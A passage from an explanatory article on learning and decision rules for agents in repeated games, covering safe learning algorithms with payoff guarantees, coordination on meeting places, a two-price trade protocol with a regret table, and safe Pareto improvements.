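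One of its examples is a meeting game in which two friends prefer different pubs. The article predicts that they would end up meeting, sometimes at one pub and sometimes at the other. But it doesn't prove this, and the reasoning requires the game to be played over many rounds. The reasoning also relies on the agent choosing a hypothesis optimistically, and the agent uses the worst case only to value each hypothesis.

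### Learning while keeping a guaranteed minimum

Another approach is to learn about a counterpart while limiting how much the agent can lose by doing so. Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed that a learner should earn close to the best-response payoff against a chosen class of opponents, and close to the maximin payoff or better against all others. Chakraborty and Stone (2010), in *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, designed an algorithm along these lines for any repeated game. It looks for a pattern linking the opponent's next move to the most recent moves, up to a fixed number, and falls back on maximin if no pattern fits. Its guarantees cover every opponent except one that knows exactly how the algorithm makes its decisions.

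Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, prove a more precise result. An agent plays *T* rounds in which each action has a cost between 0 and 1, and it sees only the cost of the action it took. It also has a safe strategy that gives every action a probability of at least δ. Their algorithm has two guarantees:

- Its expected total cost is at most 1 more than that of the safe strategy.
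- Its expected total cost exceeds that of the best fixed strategy by at most about √*T*/δ, ignoring logarithmic factors.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the safe strategy is to choose each action a third of the time. The algorithm's expected loss is at most a small constant, however long it plays. Against an opponent that always favours rock, the algorithm's winnings grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

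The algorithm mixes the safe strategy with one that learns. At first it gives the learning strategy very little weight. When it estimates that the safe strategy has fallen far enough behind the best alternative, it doubles that weight and starts learning from scratch.

The safe strategy has to use every action because the agent can't learn an action's payoff without trying it. Müller and colleagues cite an earlier proof that both guarantees are impossible if the safe strategy always takes the same action. A min-then-max agent that always goes to one place therefore can't serve as the starting point, but a randomised maximin agent can.

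The theorem isn't limited to zero-sum games, so it also covers a repeated format game with only CSV and JSON. The safe strategy in that game is to choose CSV a third of the time, which earns an average of 2/3 per round. Payoffs go up to 2, so the permitted loss is 2 points in total. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent can expect at least about 665 points whatever its counterpart does.

If the counterpart always chose CSV, the agent could earn 2,000 points by doing the same, but the algorithm would be slow to take advantage. With the paper's settings, the learning strategy starts with a weight of about 0.9%, which takes about 335 rounds to double for the first time. After 1,000 rounds its weight would still be only about 4%. In a game of 100,000 rounds, it would take over completely after about 37,000. The guarantee is valuable mainly to agents that deal with each other very many times.

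*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) takes a different approach for games small enough to solve exactly. Before an agent uses a strategy tailored to its opponent, it calculates how much it could lose against the best reply and uses the result to limit its risk.

Guaranteeing a minimum payoff can also hinder coordination. Crandall and Goodrich (2010) wanted a learner that secures a minimum payoff, coordinates when interests coincide and compromises when they conflict. They knew of no algorithm that did all three in general repeated games without observing the other players' payoffs. The format game shows why this is difficult. Randomised maximin protects each agent's minimum there, but two agents with the same favourite forgo most of what they could earn.

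### Recommending a plan to strangers

The strongest remaining use for the refined rules may be designing protocols for agents that won't learn about each other before they act. A min-then-max equilibrium holds under every rule in Nehama's family of maximin refinements, so a protocol designer could recommend such an equilibrium without knowing the agents' preferences or how they break ties.

This robustness adds little on the street, because a designer would naturally recommend a single place. Any agent that prefers a meeting to a miss will go there if it expects the other to, whether it uses a worst-case rule or maximises expected payoff. Only the equilibria with several places depend on the decision rule, and they lead to fewer meetings.

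Trade is a better test, because in Nehama's example no single price gets every buyer and seller to take part. A designer could recommend the best two-price plan, with prices of 20 and 30. This plan is also an equilibrium under leximin and the protective criterion, neither of which belongs to Nehama's family of decision rules.

But the plan fails under some other rules. Suppose the price is the midpoint and a buyer with a value of 31 follows the plan and bids 30.

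| Buyer's bid | Gain if the seller asks 20 | Gain if the seller asks 30 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 20 | 11 | 0 | 1 |

A buyer that minimises its largest regret bids 20 instead of following the plan. A buyer that maximises expected payoff also bids 20, unless it thinks the seller is at least five times as likely to ask 30 as 20. Agents that used this protocol repeatedly would see how often sellers ask each price. Any that learned from this would have a reason to deviate, so the plan is stable only if agents ignore this evidence.

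The designer also needs to know the ranges of possible values. If some buyers valued the item at only 15, both prices would be too high for them and they would stay out. A seller with a low value could then no longer be sure of a sale at 20, so under min-then-max it would ask 30 instead.

Finally, the agents must know about the recommendation and expect each other to follow it. Suppose a designer tells two players on the street to meet at R, but a player that starts at LL suspects the other may ignore this and go to LL. Going to R no longer guarantees a meeting, so a min-then-max player stays at LL, where a meeting would be worth more. With meetings worth 30 minus the distance, a player that maximised expected payoff would still go to R unless it thought the chance of finding the other at LL was above 27%.

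If the designer can give the agents a way to communicate, a better option is for one agent, chosen by lot, to announce where it was already going and for the other to join it there. Agents that would have met anyway still meet at the same place, and agents that would have missed each other now meet. This resembles a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change that guarantees no player does worse than it would by default. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) explains that the idea was originally meant for players with no probabilistic beliefs about how their agents would play. For the agents on the street, the designer needs to know only that both prefer any meeting to none, and the agents don't need to share a decision rule.
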